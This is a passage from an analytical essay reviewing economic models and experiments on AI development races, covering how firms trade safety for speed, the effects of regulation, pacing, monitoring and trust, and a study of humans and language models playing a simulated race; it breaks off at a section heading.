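In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which makes "doom" less likely but delays arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. One possible reason, based on the calculation by Armstrong and his co-authors, is that a team's own precautions help it only if it wins, and a team seldom wins when it has many competitors.

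Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a firm would gain 100 by winning safely and lose 150 in a disaster, whoever caused it. Two rivals are already racing, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Even for the winner, AGI has an expected value of 50 − 75 = −25. A firm that stays out can expect to lose 75, because a disaster would harm it too. If it joins and has a one in three chance of winning, it can expect to lose about 58. It should therefore join unless its entry would push the chance of disaster above 59%. All three firms race, although they would all prefer that nobody did. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda says firms would do this "because other firms are racing."

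*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when rivals choose to deploy and reaches a more extreme result. The catastrophe term cancels out of the decision, so the size of the catastrophe deters nobody.

Firms in this position would gain from a rule that slowed them all. Bueno de Mesquita therefore argues that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. This would explain why some executives warn about AI and call for rules while investing billions in building it. It does not establish that a particular executive is sincere, because a leading company that wanted to hold back newcomers might say much the same things.

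The paper also finds that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but makes it more dangerous only when the number of firms is above the same critical number. Below that number, firms have something to gain from a safe arrival and spend part of the extra resources on safety, so a tax or cap on computing power can backfire by reducing that spending. Above it, a cap reduces the danger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. To follow this advice, a government would have to know which side of the critical number it was on. That presumably depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much winning is worth, and people disagree about both.

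The authors also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety before speed, because private firms might respond by being more careful. Similarly, they expect that if a firm convincingly commits to a slower pace, its competitors will slow down too. The public project is worthwhile only if it has this effect on others, since otherwise it adds another competitor where there are already many.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

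In Polborn's 2026 model, more firms make the race more dangerous, but in the 2025 model the race is most dangerous with two players, provided that no player values winning more than survival. In the example above, raising the number of players from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 32% when α = 30, and from 7% to 4.5% when α = 3.

The difference comes from what each model leaves out. In the earlier model, players have no budget to divide and all end up equally lax about safety, so adding a player creates no new source of danger. It also makes a small advantage less useful, because there are more rivals to beat. Dying is as bad for a player when five die as when two do, so the usual argument that the harm is spread over more parties mostly fails. In the later model, splitting the resources shifts them towards speed.

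A merger that leaves a single developer removes the race in both models. Whether merging five developers into four, or three into two, helps depends on which model is closer to the truth. The later model seems closer for AI, since developers have to divide scarce chips and staff between speed and safety.

### Three developers and a common rule

Gan tries to estimate how much difference racing makes. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

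Every month of using a capable model carries some risk, and so does every step of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge accumulates with time and reduces both risks. A slower developer therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. A disaster at one developer ruins all three. If no disaster occurs, each developer has a valuable business, and one also wins a prize that makes up half of the total value. A developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the prize.

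| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They count all the danger they add for one another, but the prize still rewards speed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
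| A common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximises the developers' joint profit and nearly eliminates capability research. The takeoff still ends within six years because total computing power doubles every six months and more capable models do research faster. For readers who think a delay of that length is politically impossible, the last row shows a rule with a 12-month limit, which still leaves a 47% chance of disaster.

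Gan explains the gap by asking how much safety a developer must get in return for one more month of delay. He measures this by cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over the whole takeoff. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing developer requires

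Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, π the prize's share of total value, and κ the advantage that a month's head start gives in the contest. With N = 3, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, this is about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. Waiting for profits accounts for 0.25 of those points. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the prize supplies the remaining 7.5.

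The share of the problem that Gan's model attributes to the prize depends on whether he removes its reward for speed before or after making developers count all the danger they add for one another. Removing the reward first cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers first count all the danger, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the reward afterwards closes only 39% of that gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to anything that rewards speed, including the prize, as one that counts all of it.

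Restraint by a single developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster is still 57%. The improvement is 27% of what the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. Rivals also slow down in response in Bueno de Mesquita et al.'s model, but in Gan's the response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one developer would make the others speed up.

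In its ideal form, open publication works much better. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the prize would no longer reward speed. Each developer's research would also advance all three at once, and each would have to consider all the danger it added. They would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. In practice, developers publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals read what they publish, which Gan's model leaves out. Publishing safety findings may be valuable, but it doesn't remove the advantage of being ahead.

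The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so developers in the model would still have a reason to race. Audits might still make them do more safety work. If all three developers raised the share of their computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%. They would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which would offset part of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of disaster would be 4%.

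### How much of the gap Gan assumed

The first row of the table reflects Gan's assumptions and is not a finding. He took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose these figures by judgment. He assumed that racing developers would devote half their computing power to capability research, and then chose κ to produce that result. The prize's contribution is large mostly because of this step, in which he assigned to the prize whatever the other causes could not explain. Gan acknowledges this and calls the calculation an illustrative scenario.

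The model calculates how far a common rule would slow the developers and how much safer it would make them, rather than taking these as inputs. Both results hold up fairly well when he changes the inputs. If the takeoff at racing speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule stretches it to 84 months and leaves a 4% chance of disaster. If racing carries a 25% chance of disaster instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. But the gap between the two risks is then only 21 percentage points, and the prize accounts for a smaller share of it, 44% on average, so the failure to count the danger to others becomes the larger cause.

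The method stops working when the assumed danger is below about 12%. Developers would then put more than half their computing power into capability research even without a prize for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates also cover futures without a full-speed takeoff, so the estimate for a race should be higher, but many people would still put it below 12%.

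The results depend more on κ, the advantage of a head start, than on any other number Gan fitted. With κ = 0.075, a developer that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. If κ were half as large, developers would use 8% of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of disaster would be 49%. If κ were twice as large, they would use 95%, the most the model allows. Gan has no market data to estimate κ, so evidence on whether customers stay with the first good AI model would improve the calculation more than another opinion about the chance of disaster.

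Gan's game also fixes how much computing power developers devote to safety, so he shows that they would go too fast, but not that they would devote too little to safety. Customers don't influence developers' choices in the game either, although a developer can take computing power for safety from customers instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) examines this possibility for a single developer under a regulator. If customers give up services equal to about two months of average supply, and the developer does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 51% without delaying capability. A developer could therefore reduce the risk considerably without falling behind, although it would lose revenue and might eventually be unable to buy more chips.

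Unlike Tsoy's model, in which businesses prefer a controllable product, none of these four models includes customers with that preference. They assume that precautions reduce a developer's speed or strength and bring it no sales. The models therefore show what follows if the pessimists are right about incentives, but they can't show whether the pessimists are right.

### When safety work also raises capability

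RLHF fits all these models poorly, because the same training made AI both better behaved and more useful. In Armstrong et al.'s model, if safety work recovers a fraction b of the speed lost to it, the score becomes c − (1 − b)s, and the leader can choose safety of D / [e(1 − b)]. With a lead of 0.2, raising b from 0 to 0.5 increases the safety the leader can choose from 0.2 to 0.4 when e = 1, and from 0.4 to 0.8 when e = 0.5. At b = 1, safety no longer slows a team down, so every team takes all precautions.

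This is the optimists' case in its simplest form, but it treats capability only as a way of arriving sooner. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let higher performance make safety harder to achieve, with a parameter θ for the strength of the effect. If θ = 0.5, a 10% improvement in performance lowers safety by about 5%, so safety work that also improved performance would undo some of its own benefit.

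In Polborn's model, the effect of safety work depends on its type. Suppose a new method halves the danger at every level of looseness. In his example, the equilibrium chance of disaster does not depend on how steeply danger rises with looseness, so the players relax their restrictions until the chance of disaster returns to its earlier level, unless they run out of restrictions to relax. A method that made a tightly restricted system nearly as useful as a loose one would work better, because relaxing restrictions would then do less to help a player win. This corresponds to a lower α, and in the example with two players, lowering α from 30 to 3 reduced the danger from 42% to 7%.

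In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm that moves resources from speed to safety lowers its chance of winning. If safety work also brought speed, the firm would lose less by doing it and would presumably do more, but AGI would also arrive sooner, so the overall danger could rise or fall.

In Gan's model, developers respond to better safety methods by racing harder. If safety research produces knowledge 25% faster and developers keep the same pace, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 63%. But developers then raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Safety work that directly advanced capability would speed up the race further.

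Safety research that also advances capability would undermine the common rule too. The rule allows 0.06% of computing power for capability research, while safety research gets 5%. If a tenth of the safety research also advanced capability, it would contribute as much as a capability share of 0.5%, about eight times what the rule allows. The chance of disaster was already 12% at a share of 0.33%, so the rule would leave at least twice the danger that Gan calculates, even if developers did no other capability research. In his companion paper, Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before it knows how productive safety research will be, except when safety research also advances capability. An inspector would also have to tell the two kinds of research apart, and a developer that wanted to go faster would have an incentive to label its capability research as safety research.

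## Models in which rivals watch and answer each other

In the models so far, each developer chooses its pace once, so a developer that speeds up keeps whatever advantage it gains. Real developers see new AI models from their rivals every few months and can change pace in response. A developer gains less from speeding up if its rival does the same, and loses less by slowing down if its rival slows down too. The economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University have written two papers on whether such responses can restrain a race without an agreement or a regulator.

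### A race against a rising safety line

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or limiting capability growth to a speed that safety work can match. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this voluntarily. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and can change it at any moment. The level of capability that people can safely handle rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1.

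There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below this safety line. Above the line there is a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, which may grow as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because the hazard lasts until safety catches up with existing models.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. If both race, both profits grow at α − β. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ above the line, one unit of current profit is worth

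1 / (r − g(α − β)) if both firms pace along the safety line forever, and

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if both race forever.

Suppose α = 0.4, β = 0.2, r = 0.3 and g = 0.5, with time in years. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5, and racing is worth 1/(0.1 + λ). The two are equal when the hazard λ is 0.1 per year, and both firms are better off pacing when it is higher.

Below that level they prefer to race, even though a hazard of 0.09 a year means a 59% chance of a disaster within ten years. The firms accept this risk because a disaster costs them only their future profits, which they discount heavily. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted any of society's losses would find it easier to pace.

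### Why preferring to pace is not enough

At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 5 to each firm and racing only 4. If the firms had to choose once and for all, the paper's payoff formulas would give this table:

| Hazard 0.15, one choice forever | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 5, 5 | 2.2, 6.7 |
| **Race** | 6.7, 2.2 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each firm would race, since 6.7 is more than 5 and 4 is more than 2.2.

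The first firm gets 6.7 only if the rival keeps pacing while it falls further behind. If the rival sees the change at once and also races, the first firm never gets a lead, because neither can go faster than 1, and it gets 4 instead of the 5 it had from pacing. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium because the rival responds quickly, and both firms' preference for pacing would not be enough without that response.

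Fudenberg and Koh build this response into a simple plan. A firm that is behind races until it draws level. A firm that is ahead waits for it, sometimes after racing a little further first. Once level, both keep to the safety line. With a constant hazard, the conditions are as follows:

| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Racing; permanent pacing is impossible |
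| Between the two boundaries | 0.1 to 0.2 | Both racing and the pacing plan |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.2 | The pacing plan, but not racing in every situation |

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but if each expects the other to race whatever happens, both race. A firm can't change this outcome by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader whose rival never slows can pace until the rival catches up and then resume racing, but this is worth 0.3396 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. If the rival followed the pacing plan, the same slowdown would begin a permanently safe path.

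Above the upper boundary, a firm gains nothing from racing even if its rival never responds. At a hazard of 0.25, racing against a rival that always paces is worth 4, while pacing is worth 5. The single-choice version is then an assurance game. A firm with a lead would also slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because it values the period of safety more than the part of the lead it gives up.

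For a hazard that grows with distance from the line, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Faster safety progress then makes pacing easier to sustain, and so does a higher hazard. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example moves the boundaries from 0.1 and 0.2 down to 0.04 and 0.08. Pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are more patient, but only if the hazard grows, because patient firms give more weight to the dangers they would reach late in a race. When the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger however close g comes to 1, so even very fast safety progress doesn't guarantee pacing.

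The plan also fails if the firms adopt it too late. By the paper's formulas, at a hazard of 0.15 two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety needs less than about one year to catch up with them. At a hazard of 0.25, the limit is about two years. If safety needs longer, the firms race forever, because a long pause would bring danger without growth. Firms that could easily keep an agreement to pace if they began early might therefore be unable to start one a few years later.

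The plan is demanding for the leader, which has to let its rival catch up and ends up with half the market. In the single-choice model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a leader uses its lead to take precautions and still wins. To follow this plan, a developer that defends its lead as a safety measure would have to be willing to lose it.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a speed-up only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, before a new model goes on sale and the rival sees it. A firm that switches to top speed can then go unnoticed for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can never close this gap, because from then on both firms move at top speed.

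Between the two boundaries, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. For the example, their formulas give these limits:

| Hazard | Value of joint racing (pacing is worth 5) | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | Pacing never holds |
| 0.11 | 4.8 | 0.5 years |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 3.1 years |
| 0.18 | 3.6 | 7.1 years |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | Any delay |

A delay of a few months does little harm here unless the firms only slightly prefer pacing. But if growth, danger and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the limit of 3.1 years would shrink to less than four months, and an ordinary gap between training and release could start a race.

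Hidden models also make racing an equilibrium again at high hazards, at least for firms that start even. If one firm slows down while the other races, it falls behind without reducing the danger, which depends only on the leader.

Firms that want to pace therefore have a reason to show each other their unreleased models, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company. This reason may be stronger than the paper suggests, because a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and loss of control could begin during that use. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model creates neither profit nor danger until its release.

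### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, removes the option of going slowly. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can't start again. In a revised version from August 2026, Fudenberg and Koh justify the assumption that firms can't restart by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. Also unlike in the later paper, the danger comes from developing new technology rather than using what exists, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. This would fit a technology with an unknown threshold that is fatal to cross.

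If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at its starting level. The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it wrongly believed that its rival would stay at its current level. That belief makes the firm as optimistic as possible about the profits from going further, so if it would still stop, going further can't be worthwhile.

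A firm at the upper limit also knows that if it stops, its rival will stop at once. It can therefore stop without fear of falling behind. Neither firm goes past the limit, even though each would have kept going if it expected the other to.

One of the paper's examples shows how far that can be. The firms compete for shares of a growing prize. Each step raises the value of the prize at a rate of 0.3 and wins a larger share for the firm that takes it, which adds another 0.5 when the firms are level. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each step. A firm continues as long as its rate of gain exceeds the hazard, so the upper limit is about 3.5 steps, where the hazard reaches 0.8. The lower limit is about 1.9 steps.

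The chance of a disaster before the firms reach the lower limit is 44%, and before they reach the upper limit it is 78%. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both firms continue to the upper limit. If the firms always split the prize equally, with no extra share for the leader, both limits would fall to one step and the chance of disaster would fall to 22%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that perfect monitoring between rational firms can end a race without making it safe.

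The result also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing models remained dangerous, a firm would compare its rate of gain with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how much one more step raises the hazard λ. Suppose each step adds 0.1 to the hazard and r is 0.1. A firm that gains 0.3 per step stops if the hazard is already 0.1, because 0.3 is less than 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. It continues if the hazard is 0.9, because 0.3 is more than 0.1/1 = 0.1. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already expects an early disaster has little future profit to protect.

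### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose now that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the average delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. There are still equilibria in which both firms stop.

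How long is long enough? Fudenberg and Koh use an example with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and a constant hazard of 1, which means that a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes. One unit of current profit is worth 10 if both stop, about 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 to a firm that stops while its rival never does. The critical average delay is

(λ − α + β) / (rα) = 15.

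In this example, firms that trust each other can be trapped in a race only if news travels at least fifteen times more slowly than disaster. If news travels faster than that, every equilibrium ends with the firms stopping. But each firm would rather stop second, so each waits for the other, as in a war of attrition. Their waiting takes the technology past the upper limit, though only by an amount of the same order as the average delay. Slow news is therefore a small problem here, as long as each firm is sure that the other would stop too.

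### Three zones of trust

The problem is much worse if a firm suspects that its rival would never stop, perhaps because the rival thinks the danger is imaginary. In this model, trust means the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational. A rational rival stops when it learns that the other firm has stopped. With the same numbers and an average delay of 2, there are three zones:

- If trust is below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational.
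- If trust is between 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody stops.
- If trust is above 17%, a firm can afford to stop first. There is then an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever, and it falls to a quarter whenever the odds that a rival is rational double.

These percentages are low because racing in the example is worth barely a ninth as much as a joint stop. With a milder hazard, firms would need more trust. The exact boundaries of the zones matter less than their order and the finding that distrust can ruin two firms that would both have stopped.

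### How better monitoring can make things worse

The effect of faster news about a rival depends on the level of trust. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also helps a firm that has agreed to stop at a set moment to cheat slightly, by racing on until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof is dangerous when news is slow, because the race and the hazard continue in the meantime. Fast news makes that danger small enough that each firm waits for the other, so neither stops.

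Suppose each firm thinks there is about a one in twelve chance that its rival is rational. Stopping beside a rival that never stops costs a firm 0.44 compared with racing. At odds of eleven to one against, stopping must therefore bring a benefit of at least 4.8 in the case where the rival is rational. The paper's formulas give the following benefits:

| Average delay | Benefit of stopping at the agreed moment instead of waiting for proof | Benefit of stopping first instead of racing | What can happen |
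|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9 | 1.0 | Rational firms may stop together or may race |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | One firm can stop first and the other follow |

Cutting the delay from 4 to 1 removes the only way of stopping that worked, and no other way works until the delay falls to about 0.56. Even then the improvement may be small. At a delay of 0.5, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%, compared with up to 30% with no delay. If trust is below about 5%, no monitoring is fast enough to bring the firms into the safest zone.

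Faster news would do no such harm if the firms trusted each other fully. The danger comes from improving monitoring only partly between rivals who deeply distrust each other. The remedy might be much faster monitoring or better reasons for trust, so the result is not an argument for secrecy. It also depends on stopping being permanent. A firm that could restart would lose less by stopping first, and its threat to restart could deter the other from racing on. Fudenberg and Koh point out, however, that such threats could also sustain races beyond the upper limit.

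### Why information was dangerous in the older models

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms also observe one another's capabilities, but this allows them to pace. The opposite results can't come from the kind of information, since it is the same in both models.

The models differ in what a team can do with this information. In the older model, a leader that learns its rival is close cuts its precautions, because it cannot show restraint and see whether the rival does the same. In the newer one, a firm in that position also knows that the rival can match any speed-up. A narrow gap then encourages restraint, because neither firm can expect to pull ahead.

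Later work also qualifies the older result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for performance in a race to adopt a dangerous military technology, and compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* uses the same three settings and finds that disclosure makes rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they discover they are close. Disclosure can therefore reduce risk even when nobody can respond to it, provided the gap turns out to be large.

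For AI, this means that publishing capabilities is most useful if developers can adjust their pace afterwards and rivals can see them do so. Test scores of released models only partly meet this condition, because they show who was ahead some months ago but not who is speeding up now.

### Two equal firms and free safety progress

Both papers concentrate on two firms with the same profit function and the same top speed. An immediate response is so effective because the firms are equally fast. If one firm had more chips and could advance faster, it would build a lead even against a rival that responded at once, so it would have more reason to speed up. The best Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than the American leaders, so this is a serious gap in the theory.

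More firms would also make it harder for them to trust each other. The argument for the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if they all see each other and are all known to be rational. But if a developer has four rivals and gives each an independent 90% chance of being rational, there is only a 66% chance that all four are rational. Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that if firms just behind the leader add to the danger too, one firm's exit would make the race safer for those that remain and might encourage them to race for longer.

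The firms in these models also know the hazard and agree about it. In the pacing example, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.15 prefers joint pacing, while a firm that believes it is 0.05 values joint racing at 6.7 and pacing at 5. The second firm will race, and no threat from the first would change that. Both firms in the models can also see where the safety line is. Real developers would have to agree on how much capability current methods can control, and each would have a commercial reason to set the line higher.

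The most important limit of Fudenberg and Koh's model for studying investment is that safety advances by itself. Nobody pays for g, and neither firm can raise it. The model therefore explains when firms will accept delay, but not when they will put money, staff or computing power into control research. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms do pay for safety, but they can't respond to each other over time.

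Their formulas do suggest how pacing would change the incentive to spend. In the example with a constant hazard, two firms that race forever get 1/(0.1 + λ) whatever the value of g, so faster safety progress is worth nothing to them. If they pace, the rate of safety progress determines how fast their profits can grow, and raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the value of pacing from 5 to about 5.6 for each firm. If the hazard grew with distance above the line, racing firms would also gain something from faster safety progress, because they would be closer to the line at every date.

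So a pair of firms that paces has a commercial reason to fund control research. But each firm gains the same 0.6 whichever one pays. If the research cost 0.8, their combined gain of about 1.1 would exceed the cost, but a firm that paid alone would lose about 0.2. Even firms that had solved the problem of speed would need a way to share the cost of the research that lets them go faster.

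## Experiments and simulated races

The formal models assume that players know the payoffs and calculate correctly. Real people may be more cautious or more reckless, and may copy or punish one another for reasons the payoffs don't include. A few researchers have therefore paid volunteers to take part in simulated races and recorded their choices.

### A race for a hundred points

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched online volunteers in pairs and asked each to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same moment and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine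 rounds on average. Each round also paid a few points:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever had taken more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. The winner, or both players if they tied, then risked a "setback" that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% that was fixed for each race. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

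If both players stick to one choice for nine rounds, the paper's formulas give these expected earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, Unsafe earns a player more whatever the rival does, and two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs in the table form an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other.

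But players can change their choice from round to round, which undermines the safe outcome. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of a setback is then only 10%, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59. A tiny lead is worth as much as a large one, as in the most decisive contests in Polborn's model.

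### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to influence how often that player chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. In races with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Unsafe play was therefore only about eight percentage points lower at a maximum risk of 90% than at 10%. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When success strongly influences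 which strategies spread, the model predicts almost universal Unsafe play up to a maximum risk of about 60% and almost none above it. Real players' choices showed no such sharp drop, and the model fits them best when that influence is weak.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. This analysis was exploratory, so its results warrant more caution than those from testing a prediction made in advance.

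The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest analysis, among players who had just chosen Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice (coefficient 0.61). An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

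Such behaviour would fit Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals respond to each other, but the estimated strength of the copying depends on the method of analysis. In the preregistered statistical model, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their estimates don't isolate the effect of one move on the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. Pairing people with a computer that chose Unsafe at random would test that effect more directly.

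The evidence for the paper's title claim, that falling behind makes players reckless, is weaker still. In the fullest analysis, each additional step a player is ahead lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the same coefficients imply that a lead slightly raises the odds of choosing it again. A simpler analysis, which estimates a single effect of position for all players, also gives a small positive effect of a lead on Unsafe choices.

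Even if players who fell behind did take more risks, they might have been trying to catch up, or they might have given up on winning. A player who had given up had reason to choose Unsafe, because it paid more in every round and the loser could not suffer a setback. A real developer that falls behind still faces the dangers of its own systems.

The experiment also had no group of players without a rival, so we can't tell how much of the Unsafe play competition caused. Some people might have chosen the faster and better-paid option anyway. The participants were mostly young adults rather than executives, and 44% were from South Africa. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for about 20 minutes' work. They had no colleagues or regulator to consider, and they couldn't talk to their competitor. I would be surprised if none of these differences affected the results, though the direction isn't obvious.

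### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). A language model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so the researchers first tested comprehension, using 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected earnings 17% of the time.

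The model's choices also depended on how the researchers described the game. Under identical rules, it never chose Unsafe at any level of risk when the story was about technology companies, but did so up to about a third of the time with other stories. Its moves are therefore poor evidence of strategy. The published comprehension test covers only this model, so it is unclear how well the newer models in the main comparison understood the race.

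That comparison covered seven newer models and the human players over the first five rounds. The researchers also trained a program to predict each population's next move from five facts about the race, and measured how much its predictions depended on the rival's previous move.

| Players | Average Unsafe rate | Reliance on rival's previous move | Pattern of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 56% | 48% | Very varied |
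| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | No single strong influence |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43%, but misleading | Almost always Unsafe at 10% maximum risk, almost never at 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | Usually a Safe start, then responsive to the rival |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | Almost uniformly cautious |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is within two percentage points of the human average, but its rival's last move does little to predict its next one. If a rival became more careful, many people might do the same, but GPT-5.4-nano probably would not. Claude Opus 5 responds sharply to risk, unlike the human players, but its average hides this. The 43% in its row is misleading because two copies of the model facing the same risk make the same choices, so each copy's last move only indicates the level of risk.

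Instructions also strongly affected the models' choices. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as bold instead of cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone who simulates a race with language models can therefore get almost any level of recklessness by changing a sentence in the prompt. Unsafe play showed no steady trend across races among three, four and five copies of a model. These races can't settle whether fewer developers would be safer, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

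### When everyone shares the loss

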